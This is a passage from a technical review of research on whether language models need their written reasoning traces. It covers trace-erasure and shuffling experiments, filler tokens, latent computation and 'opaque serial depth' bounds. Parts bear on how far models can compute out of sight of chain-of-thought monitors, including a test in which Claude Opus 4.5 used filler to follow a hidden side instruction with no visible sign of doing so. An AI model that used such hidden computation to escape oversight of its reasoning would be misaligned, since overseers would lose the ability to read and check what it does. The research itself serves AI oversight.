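If a model is right on 90% of long A5 lists, any shallow imitation of its traces must be at a distance of at least about 0.88 from them. Therefore, no method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of steps and keep the accuracy. A method that keeps the accuracy can only drop text that a shallow circuit could reconstruct from the rest of the trace. Passing vectors instead of tokens between passes does not avoid the limit, because each pass is still shallow.

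Locality concerns the last step, in which the model produces its answer in one pass after the trace ends. A shallow circuit can therefore compute that answer from the question and the finished trace, so all the serial work must already be in the trace. The same holds for edited traces, so accuracy after any edit is at most what the best shallow circuit could achieve from the remaining text.

High accuracy after an edit shows that the answer was still readable. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model may fail to read an answer that is still there when the text is unusual. He and colleagues built two transformers by hand that write identical traces for A5, ending in many copies of the answer. One answers with the most frequent element in the trace. The other first checks that the trace has its normal form and gives a fixed answer if it does not. Both are always right on their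 own traces. When He and colleagues shuffled the tokens, the first model's accuracy stayed at 1.000 and the second's fell to between 0.015 and 0.018, even though the answer was just as easy to read off.

### Small transformers on tasks with known ceilings

He et al. trained transformers with two, four and eight layers from scratch. Some learned to write the running product after every element of the list and then answer. On A5, these models reached 1.000 accuracy at every length up to 128. When filler tokens, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the trace, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 0.0167 expected from guessing.

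Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers did not change this. He and colleagues applied three versions of it to partly trained models on lists of 32 elements. Afterward, the models' accuracy was 0.709 to 0.804 with their traces and 0.014 to 0.019 without them.

The two groups with a ceiling of 1 were controls. A shallow circuit can solve both tasks, but models that had learned to write traces still fell to the guessing rate on them when the trace was erased. On parity, erasing the trace lowered these models' accuracy from 1.000 to about one half, even though models trained to answer without a trace solved parity almost perfectly in 15 of 18 training runs. The trace-writing models therefore needed their traces on these tasks because of what they had learned. On A5, the theoretical limit and this learned dependence would produce the same drop, so the drop alone cannot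 distinguish between them.

During training, the models without traces received the correct running product as a target at every position, like Li and colleagues' "hint" models. Training failed without these extra targets, even on sums of eight numbers modulo 60. With them, models at length 128 solved the sums completely. On A4 × Z5, they were right a quarter of the time, because they had learned to narrow the answer to four candidates and guessed among them. On S5, runs that learned to tell even products from odd ones scored about 1/60, and the others about 1/120.

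These models can also be used to measure latent reach, the number of consecutive steps a model can carry out without writing them down. He and colleagues define the tracked prefix as the longest opening stretch of the list over which the model gets every running product right at least 90% of the time. On A5, the tracked prefix was about 8 elements with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. In the shallower models, it hardly changed as the list grew. The eight-layer figure comes from lists of at most 128 elements, so it may be an underestimate.

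Earlier experiments found the same dependence on depth. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), the number of layers that a transformer needed for 90% accuracy on A5 rose with the length of the list. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, trained models with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists and recorded the furthest position $n$ at which a model was still 95% accurate. The results fit

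$$\text{layers} = 4.8\,\log_2 n - 15.8$$

so each doubling of the list cost about five more layers. Making the model wider helped much less, since each doubling of the width added only about seven elements.

For eight layers, this formula gives a reach of about 31, but He and colleagues measured 110. Latent reach evidently depends on the training and the accuracy threshold as well as the number of layers. In a deep model, it could be much longer than either figure. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers can handle $n$ elements, so 45 layers would be enough for 1,024. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues, 2026) found a similar logarithmic rule for state-space models, another family of language-model designs, but the width of its general construction grows exponentially with the length of the list.

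Depth alone does not explain one result from He and colleagues. They trained four-layer models to write running products only at intervals, such as every second, fourth or eighth one. These models all stayed at the guessing rate, while models that wrote every product succeeded. Four layers can track about 30 elements without writing anything, so two multiplications between written steps should have been easy. The likelier cause is that these models had fewer correct intermediate results to learn from during training.

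### The same task in words

He and colleagues then gave the A5 task to Alibaba's open Qwen3 reasoning models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters. They represented each of the 60 permutations as an orientation of an object, with a name such as "Upright-North". The prompt stated the starting orientation, listed the rotations in order, and included a table of where each rotation leads from every orientation. The model could write up to 2,048 tokens before it had to name the final orientation.

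With its full trace, the largest model was right on 62% of lists with four rotations, 29% with eight and 4% with sixteen. With filler in place of the trace, or with no trace, no model exceeded 3% at any length. Guessing would be right 1.7% of the time.

These numbers match the predicted ceiling, but the theorem does not explain them because it concerns long lists, and even the small two-layer transformers can easily handle a list of four rotations. The Qwen3 models had to read an unfamiliar multiplication table from the prompt, and they apparently could not use it several times in a row without writing out the steps.

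The controls support this reading. On sums modulo 60, disguised as orientations in the same way, the largest model's accuracy with four rotations fell from 60% to 1%. He and colleagues had expected almost no loss on the solvable groups, but report that they were wrong. The models seem to have worked through every list one rotation at a time, even when the group allowed shortcuts. This is still serial necessity for these models under these conditions, but it comes from what they learned.

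### Mathematics benchmarks

Nobody knows the ceiling for ordinary mathematics problems. He et al. used MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult American school competition. They tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller reasoning models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had derived from Qwen models. After each model finished its trace, they replaced it, closed the reasoning section of the output and made the model state its answer immediately.

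Replacing the whole trace with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.52 to 0.60, leaving it between 0.13 and 0.33. The largest model had the highest remaining accuracy. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on AIME 2024 and 0.69 on AIME 2025. An empty trace, random tokens and a repeated question gave results within 0.11 of those for filler, so the strangeness of a long run of identical tokens cannot explain most of the loss.

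Further training made little difference to the pattern. He and colleagues trained some Qwen3 models with rewards for correct answers and others with random rewards. When filler replaced the trace, accuracy fell from 0.853 to 0.266 in an 8-billion-parameter model from the first group and from 0.870 to 0.226 in a 4-billion-parameter model from the second. The researchers excluded three other cases from the comparison because the model did not use its trace when forced to answer, so no edit had any effect.

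Once the trace is erased, accuracy depends heavily on how the model has to answer. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) removed the traces of three open models on AIME 2025 and collected answers in two ways. When the models could write freely, and so could work the problem out again in the answer, DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46% of the problems and OLMo-3.1-32B solved 28%. When a fixed phrase forced them to answer at once, both scored 0%.

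The replacement text can also mislead the model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced each trace with one of similar length that the same model had written for another problem. This lowered the average probability of the original answer in every model. But a trace for another problem usually states another answer, and a model may simply copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters usually adopted a wrong final answer even when it followed correct reasoning. Neutral filler avoids this difficulty.

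The losses on MATH-500 and AIME show that the models depended on their traces when they had to answer at once. Proving that the traces were necessary would require a known limit on accuracy without a trace that is lower than the models' accuracy with one, and neither benchmark has such a limit. In the controls, models lost nearly all their accuracy on sums that a shallow circuit can do, so even a large loss doesn't prove that a trace is necessary.

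### Keeping part of the trace, or changing its order

Truncation keeps the first part of the trace and discards the rest. He and colleagues compared accuracy after truncation with the share of problems for which the correct answer already appeared somewhere in the part they kept. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the two rose together:

| Share of the trace kept | Accuracy | Correct answer already present |
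|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| 75% | 0.600 | 0.683 |

The model was right about as often as the correct answer appeared in the trace for it to copy. This is only rough evidence of copying, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and can appear in a trace by coincidence. Accuracy after the first quarter of the trace was lower than it should have been if the model had settled on its answer at the start and the rest of the trace had no effect. Garcia found a compatible result in smaller models, which committed to their final answer early in the trace in fewer than 5% of cases.

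In experiments by He and colleagues, shuffling the sentences of a trace changed accuracy by at most 0.045. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the trace did, to 0 on AIME and 0.333 on MATH-500 for the largest model. The correct answer still appeared as a string in 33% to 45% of those token-shuffled traces.

Chen and colleagues found much the same on AIME 2025, and they also shuffled whole words:

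| Model | Original trace | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% | 78.0% | 77.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% | 90.9% | 62.2% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 16.3% |

Line order mattered more when the answer was a program. Shuffling the lines lowered the three models' accuracy on competitive programming problems by 2 to 10 percentage points, although the paper's abstract reports a loss of less than half a point from line shuffling.

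The steps of a mathematical trace may still depend on each other. All of these experiments shuffle a finished trace, which usually already contains the answer, often several times. When Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS-120B's traces, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. The 73.3% also fits Locality, since there is often little left to work out at the end of a trace. In one problem, the model finds that two number bases, 21 and 49, meet the conditions and adds them to get 70. With every 70 masked, a model could still add 21 and 49 in a single pass.

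He and colleagues argue that token shuffling lowers accuracy because putting the tokens back in order is serial work, which one pass cannot do. Their theory does not establish this. Their two hand-built transformers show that one model can fail on a shuffled trace from which another easily reads the answer. Low accuracy after shuffling or truncation may therefore reflect the model's difficulty reading unfamiliar text. This ambiguity matters less with erasing, because the replacement contains nothing from the trace.

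Erasing the trace removes every correct step, so it is a very different intervention from changing one step. A model whose accuracy falls to 1/60 without its trace might still repair a single wrong running product with one lookup, or it might continue from the wrong product.

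## What filler tokens can and cannot replace

A written trace gives a model intermediate results that it can read back and extra token positions where it can compute. Filler provides only the positions. He et al. replaced traces that models had already written with filler, and accuracy fell. Other researchers have added filler where a model would otherwise answer immediately, to see whether accuracy rises. If it does, the model needed more tokens but did not need them to contain intermediate results.

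### More width, the same depth

When a model reads a question followed by 100 dots, it computes a vector for every dot at every layer. Each vector can take in information from the question through attention, and the position that produces the answer can then attend to these vectors. The dots therefore give the model 100 more positions in which to store and combine partial results.

Filler tokens do not allow a longer chain of steps. Each dot is the same whatever the model has computed so far, so it cannot carry a result from the last layer at one position to the first layer at the next. The model can process all the dots in one forward pass, so filler, like a longer prompt, adds only parallel computation.

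Some tasks, such as finding the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36, have both a sequential and a parallel method. Euclid's method divides 84 by 36, which leaves 12, and then divides 36 by 12, which leaves no remainder, so the answer is 12. Each division needs the remainder from the one before, and larger numbers can need many divisions. A model could instead use each filler position to test one candidate from 1 to 36, all at the same time, and then pick the largest that divides both numbers. This takes far more computation in total but fewer consecutive steps. Filler can replace written steps if a parallel method like this exists and the model has learned it.

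The filler has to come after the question, because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on products of four-digit numbers. The model was right 71.8% of the time without filler, 80.7% with the word "pause" repeated after the question, and 73.4% with the same filler before it.

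### Teaching small transformers to use dots

Early tests on commercial models mostly found no benefit from filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarizes 2023 tests by Lanham and colleagues and others, in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. In a test the same year, GPT-4 gained about 10 percentage points on a set of mathematical word problems but showed no clear gain on three other mathematical tasks. Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to find out whether the failures came from a limit of transformers or from a skill that those particular models had not learned.

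The main task, 3SUM, asks whether a list contains three items that add up to zero. Each item is a tuple of digits, and addition works digit by digit modulo 10. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the first digits of the last three items add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, and the second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. Both sums are 0 modulo 10, so the answer is "true".

A list of $n$ items has on the order of $n^3$ triples, but one attention layer only compares pairs. With filler, a model can divide the work up:

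1. Each dot attends to two items and adds them. One dot would compute 73 + 27 = 90.
2. In the next layer, each dot looks for a third item that cancels its sum. Here 10 cancels 90.
3. The answer position checks whether any dot has found a match.

The models had 4 layers and 34 million parameters. On lists of 6 items, they learned the task with or without filler. On lists of 12, models with filler reached 100% accuracy, while models without it reached 66%, close to chance, despite training for five times as long.

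In a second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model must count the pairs in a list that add up to zero. A random shift changes the digits, and only the last token of the input identifies the shift, so the model can't start counting while it reads the list. In the best of five runs, accuracy was 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a written trace. The filler was a copy of the shifted list with dots between the items.

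Pfau and colleagues also tested whether the model used the dots to compute its answer. They froze a trained 3SUM model except for its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. The models had about twice as many dots as there were pairs to add, so an efficient method would need roughly that share of the dots.

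Learning to use the dots was hard. The successful 3SUM models trained on an equal mix of filler sequences and written traces that listed the pairwise sums in a fixed order, with no sum depending on an earlier one. In effect, each written sum showed the model what to compute at the matching dot. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on filler sequences alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs on lists of 14, no better than without filler. Of nine models trained on traces that resembled ordinary reasoning, in which each step depended on the results of earlier ones, eight did not benefit from filler, and the ninth was nearly as accurate with a tenth as much filler.

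London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, had the same difficulty with parity. Their two-layer transformers never beat chance, at any length, when they learned only from the final answer. So London and Kanade gave each filler token its own target: the $j$-th token had to report whether the string contained at least $j$ ones. If $t_j$ is 1 when it does and 0 when it does not, then

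$$\text{parity} = t_1 - t_2 + t_3 - t_4 + \dots$$

A string with five ones gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the number of ones is odd. Each $t_j$ depends directly on the input and on no other $t_j$, so the model can compute them all at once. Without filler, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits, even though those models were also trained on intermediate targets. With one filler token per bit, the models handled considerably longer strings. Earlier models succeeded on parity by writing the parity of each prefix in turn, so a model may need extra tokens for this task but does not need to read their content back.

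### What padding adds in theory

Theorists call filler tokens "padding". Adding a polynomial number of them cannot take a transformer outside TC0, the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with counting gates can solve. The circuit that simulates the forward pass gets larger, but its size stays polynomial and its depth does not change. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no polynomial number of filler tokens can replace the written products when a transformer multiplies long lists of permutations.

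Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that log-precision transformers with polynomial padding can solve every problem in TC0. They assume an idealised form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest.

The proof represents a problem as a logical formula. For 3SUM, the formula is true when there are positions $i$, $j$ and $k$ whose items add up to zero. With three variables, the construction uses $n^3$ padding tokens, one for every choice of $i$, $j$ and $k$, so a list of 12 items needs 1,728. Each token first checks its own triple. To determine whether some $k$ works for a given $i$ and $j$, a token attends to the $n$ tokens that share its $i$ and $j$ and averages their results. One success makes the average $1/n$, so the token only has to test whether the average exceeds $1/(2n)$. Each level of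 the formula requires one layer, and the formula does not get deeper as the list grows. Formulas of this kind can express everything in TC0 if they also include a quantifier meaning "for most pairs of positions".

Fewer dots were enough in the 3SUM experiment, about $n^2$, because attention did part of the search. But both $n^2$ and $n^3$ are large, so a theorem that allows $n^3$ padding tokens implies little about what 300 dots can do after a question of ordinary length.

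London and Kanade proved that constant-precision transformers can solve more problems with polynomial padding than without it. With padding, they can solve every problem in AC0, the class without counting gates. The construction gives one padding token to every gate of a circuit and one to every wire. Each level of the circuit takes two transformer layers, the first to copy values along the wires and the second to compute the gates. Without padding, constant-precision transformers cannot solve every problem in AC0, because circuits of size about $n^k$, for some fixed $k$, can simulate all of them, and some AC0 problems need larger circuits. The proof allows different weights for every input length. London and Kanade could not prove the same separation at log precision because nobody has strong enough lower bounds on the size of TC0 circuits.

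Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, worked out which assumptions these results depend on. Padded transformers are equally powerful with ordinary or idealised attention. Wider vectors don't help, nor does precision beyond $\log n$, as long as each vector holds enough bits to identify its position. Padded transformers reach AC0 with constant precision and TC0 with precision that grows with the input, and greater depth takes them further. For example, a padded transformer that repeats a block of layers about $\log n$ times can compose long lists of permutations. Svete and colleagues conjecture that unpadded transformers of similar size miss part of both classes.

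### Filler in large models

Many large models can use filler without the special training data that the small models needed. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models ten solved examples and then a problem to answer with no written reasoning. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 or from 1 to 300 followed each problem. In a third condition, the prompt repeated the problem 5 or 10 times.

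One set of problems consisted of generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. The other consisted of 907 mostly easy competition problems, about 600 of them from an American middle-school contest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models:

| Model | Arithmetic: no filler | Filler to 100 | 10 repeats | Competition: no filler | Filler to 300 | 5 repeats |
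|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 | 46.1–47.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 |

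The gains for Opus 4.5 are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o gained nothing. For DeepSeek V3, only the improvement from filler on competition problems was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and that is weak evidence given how many comparisons Greenblatt made. Gemini 3 Pro lost 21 points on arithmetic when the numbers from 1 to 100 were added as filler, but gained 15 when the prompt repeated the problem.

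Repeating the problem generally worked at least as well as adding filler, especially for weaker models. Unlike dots, a second copy lets every token in it attend to the whole problem, whereas tokens in the first copy cannot attend to what comes later. Repetition, like filler, adds no intermediate results, so it also tests what a model can do without writing any.

The longer prompt might also have helped simply by implying that a correct answer mattered. Greenblatt checked this on the competition problems with Opus 4.5. When the model was told to expect filler but given none, accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as the no-filler baseline. When it was given filler but told that the filler was a distraction, accuracy was 51.1%. Dots and the dummy text "lorem ipsum" worked about as well as counting. So the gain came from the tokens themselves, and the choice of filler hardly mattered for this model.

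For other models, the choice of filler mattered a lot. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models, and used 17 kinds of filler on some of them, including Fibonacci numbers, names of fruits and names of American states. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right without filler. Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy slightly, while names of animals lowered it to zero. The model could still multiply, but after a list of animals it abandoned the short answer format and wrote at great length.

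With the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic. GLM-5, an open Chinese model, showed no significant gain on either. GPT-5.5 already scored 99.8% and 98.5% without filler, so it had almost no room to improve.

Opus 4.6 appears to have gained 30 points on arithmetic with filler, but that figure is unreliable. Researchers cannot start the model's answer for it through its interface, so they had to ask it for filler, and it wrote out reasoning in about 90% of cases. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those cases, and the rest were probably easier.

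Training did not give Qwen3-235B the ability to benefit from filler tokens, which it mostly lacked. Baherwani and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning on multiplication and arithmetic, with filler in the worked examples. The model developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, but filler gave it no advantage that lasted into testing. Fine-tuning on examples also failed.

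Greenblatt leaves open whether filler helps with anything beyond arithmetic, since even the word problems involve a lot of calculation. Experiments with factual questions suggest that it does.

### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, whose internal vectors researchers can inspect. The tasks all had intermediate results that are easy to name:

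| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

In one of the systems of equations, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model must find 3da − 79. It has to compute 102, then 81, then 243, and finally 164. Each number depends on the one before, but filler helped DeepSeek V3 most on this kind of problem. This is consistent with the limit on depth, because DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers and a chain of four operations can fit into one pass. The extra positions apparently made the chain easier to carry out. Filler can also help with questions that chain facts. *Recent LLMs can do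 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), also by Greenblatt, reports large gains for the most capable models, and Brauer and colleagues cite a rise from 18% to 34% for Gemini 3 Pro on chains of three facts.

DeepSeek V3 also shows how much depends on the task. It doubled its accuracy on the equations, but gained nothing significant on Greenblatt's arithmetic.

Brauer and colleagues then traced how information moved through DeepSeek V3. Without filler, the answer position directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question at layer 40. With filler, that fell to 3–4%, and 13–18% went to the filler instead. The filler positions attended to the question, and information passed through them to the answer instead of going there directly.

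The researchers used the logit lens to see what the filler positions held. This method takes a vector from the middle of the network, converts it to token probabilities using the step normally applied to the final vector, and lists the most likely tokens. When the model had to add two numbers recalled from facts, the first number appeared at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was not, so the model had recalled both facts but failed to add them.

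When the model wrote out its reasoning on the equations, the logit lens showed each intermediate value just before the position where the model wrote it. With filler, the values appeared in order from earlier to later layers, as they did when the model answered at once. The computation followed the same sequence of layers as in an immediate answer but was spread over more positions. Brauer and colleagues present this as a visual comparison on one task and do not claim that the two algorithms are distinct.

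The model might not use a number in its answer even if the number is readable at a filler position. To test this, the researchers took pairs of questions that differed only in the fact, such as "Mozart's age at death plus 93" and the same question about someone else. A transformer keeps a cache of information that later positions can attend to. The researchers copied only the filler's part of the cache from the first question into the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th, and the model gave it in 6% of cases.

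The transplants could also be limited to a single number. In the sum of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of copying all the filler, while the other 41 positions had little influence. These transplants are the best evidence that models compute with filler. They show that the content of the filler positions affects the answer, but not that it accounts for the whole gain in accuracy.

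Latent computation cannot account for the gain from filler in one setting. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without worked examples, and blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. Accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with blocked filler. The blocked positions could not access the two numbers, so they could not have helped to multiply them. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may instead change how attention is distributed, or shift the answer to a more favourable position. A gain from filler therefore does not prove latent computation unless someone has checked what the filler positions contribute.

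Brauer and colleagues then recovered the intermediate results without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers, subtracted what was common to all examples, and added up the scores. They gave another language model the 50 highest-scoring tokens, but not the question, and had it guess what the first model had been computing. With the better of two judge models, the correct intermediate results were among the top two guesses in 82% to 94% of cases.

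That range covers only questions the model had answered correctly, and the judge accounts for some of the success. Without a judge, the results were among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases. For the sum of two facts in DeepSeek V3, the judge raised recovery from 35% to 82%, apparently by using related words such as the names of elements, since removing all the words brought recovery back to 36%. On the equations, which offer no such clues, recovery was already 82% without the judge, and adding it made no difference. An intention or a plan would be much harder to recover than a number, and outsiders cannot apply the method to models whose internal vectors they cannot see.

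Models can also write the filler themselves. Kimi K2.5, a later reasoning model, did so in 71% of attempts when Brauer and colleagues gave it examples and told it not to reason in words. In those attempts, writing 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 39%, and counting to 25 raised it to 46%.

The extra computation can also help a model follow an instruction separate from the visible task. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers, but to answer "N/A" if the product was odd. It followed the rule for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and filler did not change its accuracy on the products it gave. The filler showed no sign that the model was checking for anything. The result is modest, since the last digits alone determine whether a product is odd, and filler brought no significant gain on two harder rules.

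### Filler as a control

A task has serial necessity only if the model needs the content of its intermediate tokens. Comparing a trace with an immediate answer does not establish that, because the trace also adds positions. The filler control adds a third condition, in which the model gets extra tokens with nothing in them. The share of the benefit that filler recovers is

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy with filler} - \text{accuracy with no tokens}}{\text{accuracy with a trace} - \text{accuracy with no tokens}}$$

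On 2SUM-Transform, $R$ is (93.6 − 78.7)/(95.1 − 78.7), or about 0.91, so the content of the trace contributed very little that filler could not. Opus 4.5 scored 90.6% on Greenblatt's competition problems with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, so $R$ is (51.0 − 45.2)/(90.6 − 45.2), or about 0.13. The much greater length of the reasoning does not explain the difference, since counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%, slightly less than counting to 300.

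If filler does as well as the trace, the model did not need the trace's content to reach that accuracy. It may still use that content when a trace is available. A model that can solve 3SUM with only dots as filler could also write out the pairwise sums, rely on a wrong one and give a wrong answer. If an inserted error spreads on such a task, it would show that the model uses the trace's content even though it does not need it.

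Similar averages can also hide differences between individual problems, so it helps to compare the conditions problem by problem. On sums of two facts, DeepSeek V3 gained only about 3 points from filler, but filler turned about 9% of all examples from wrong to right, so it must also have turned about 6% from right to wrong.

If filler does not help, the conclusion is much weaker, because the model may never have learned to use it. The same small architecture scored about 71% on 3SUM after training on filler alone, but solved the task with dots as filler when its training also included parallel traces. The failure may also be due to the particular filler used. Testing Gemini 3 Pro on arithmetic with only counting as filler would have missed the 15-point gain from repetition. It helps to try several kinds and amounts of filler, include filler in the worked examples, and check that the model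 still answers in the right format. It also helps to compare the result with a task where filler is known to help the same model, such as the equations for DeepSeek V3.

Even a thorough search can miss a method that exists. For example, there is a shallow method for sums modulo 60, but the small transformers that He and colleagues trained to write running products had not learned to use it with filler tokens.

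## How much current models compute without writing it down

Some researchers estimate how much a particular model can compute between written tokens by counting the operations its architecture allows. Others make the model answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning, and check which questions it gets right.

### Counting operations between tokens

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step. They treat the model as a circuit of very simple gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a network $f$ is then

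$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits that compute the same function as the network, and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights, which rules out enormous lookup tables. The analyst marks certain points as interpretable, and the count starts again at each of them. In an ordinary language model these points are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is that of a single forward pass, however long the trace.

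Suppose a network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. The hidden units then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

1. In the first hidden layer, each unit does one multiplication and one ReLU, for a depth of 2.
2. In the second, each unit does four multiplications at the same time (depth 1), adds the products in two rounds of pairs (depth 2) and applies ReLU (depth 1), for a depth of 4.
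3. The output unit multiplies (depth 1) and adds four products (depth 2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Having four units side by side doesn't add to the depth, because they work in parallel.

The same accounting gives an upper bound of $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$ operations for the smallest of Google's open Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion parameters, and $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ for the largest, with 27 billion, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context. The largest model's bound is 11,662 at its maximum context of 131,072 tokens, where $\log_2 T$ is 17, and each doubling of the context adds 20 operations to that model's bound.

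### Why 11,662 operations are not 11,662 steps of reasoning

The figure is an upper bound because it comes from one particular circuit, and a shallower one may compute the same function. Finding the shallowest is generally intractable. The figure also counts levels of gates, which are much smaller than steps in an argument. Just adding up 1,152 numbers, which Gemma 3's smallest model does many times in every layer, takes 11 levels.

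DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open model, is an extreme case. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a normalisation procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. Each run adds about 100 to the model's depth, for a total of about 12,200, but the procedure has no learned parameters and could hardly store a plan.

A model may also not have learned to use all the depth its architecture provides. In experiments by He and colleagues, eight-layer transformers tracked about 110 permutations, while the much deeper Qwen3 models could not reliably follow four. A bound on depth can rule out a long serial computation between two tokens, but we can't use it to determine which shorter ones a model has learned.

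### Recurrent models and continuous latent reasoning

Such bounds are more useful for comparing architectures. In the table below, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the width of the vectors, and $T$ is the number of tokens or latent steps. The last column counts the layers and sideways steps on the longest opaque path for 60 layers and 1,000 tokens.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows like | Longest path |
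|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 60 |
| Recurrent network | $(L+T)\log D$ | 1,060 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | $L\,T(\log T + \log D)$ | 60,000 |

Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next within the same layer, so a chain of computation can run through the whole text before it moves to the next layer.

In continuous latent reasoning, which Meta's COCONUT uses, the model feeds its final vector back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. With 1,000 such steps, the model would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. Depth is even harder to bound when a memory stores vectors between conversations, because each stored vector may depend on a long history of earlier unread ones.

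The bound for recurrent networks can be far too high. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that Mamba, a recurrent design, has a mathematically equivalent parallel form whose depth is only moderately greater than that of a comparable transformer.

Looped transformers fall in between. They run the same layers several times before producing a token, so $k$ full loops multiply the depth by $k$. A 60-layer model with two loops is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model, but a developer could add more loops.

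### Which points count as readable

All these figures depend on a judgment about what people can interpret. If an observer could read COCONUT's vectors with the logit lens, each vector would count as an interpretable point and the depth would fall to that of one pass. The same applies to text diffusion models, which write a whole passage at once and revise it repeatedly. If every draft counts as readable, their depth is that of a single revision.

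Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. In the first, an observer tries to answer questions about the trained model's computation using only the information at that point. The second considers what training rewarded the model for producing there. Training a model to imitate human text favours readable output, while rewarding it only for correct answers does not specifically encourage readability.

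Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the second idea into a rule that a developer can apply before training. They call a point "natural-language-rooted" if it meets three conditions:

- Pre-training taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few with a defined function, such as a marker for the end of a text.
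- Nobody has altered the model to read those tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its own internal vectors.

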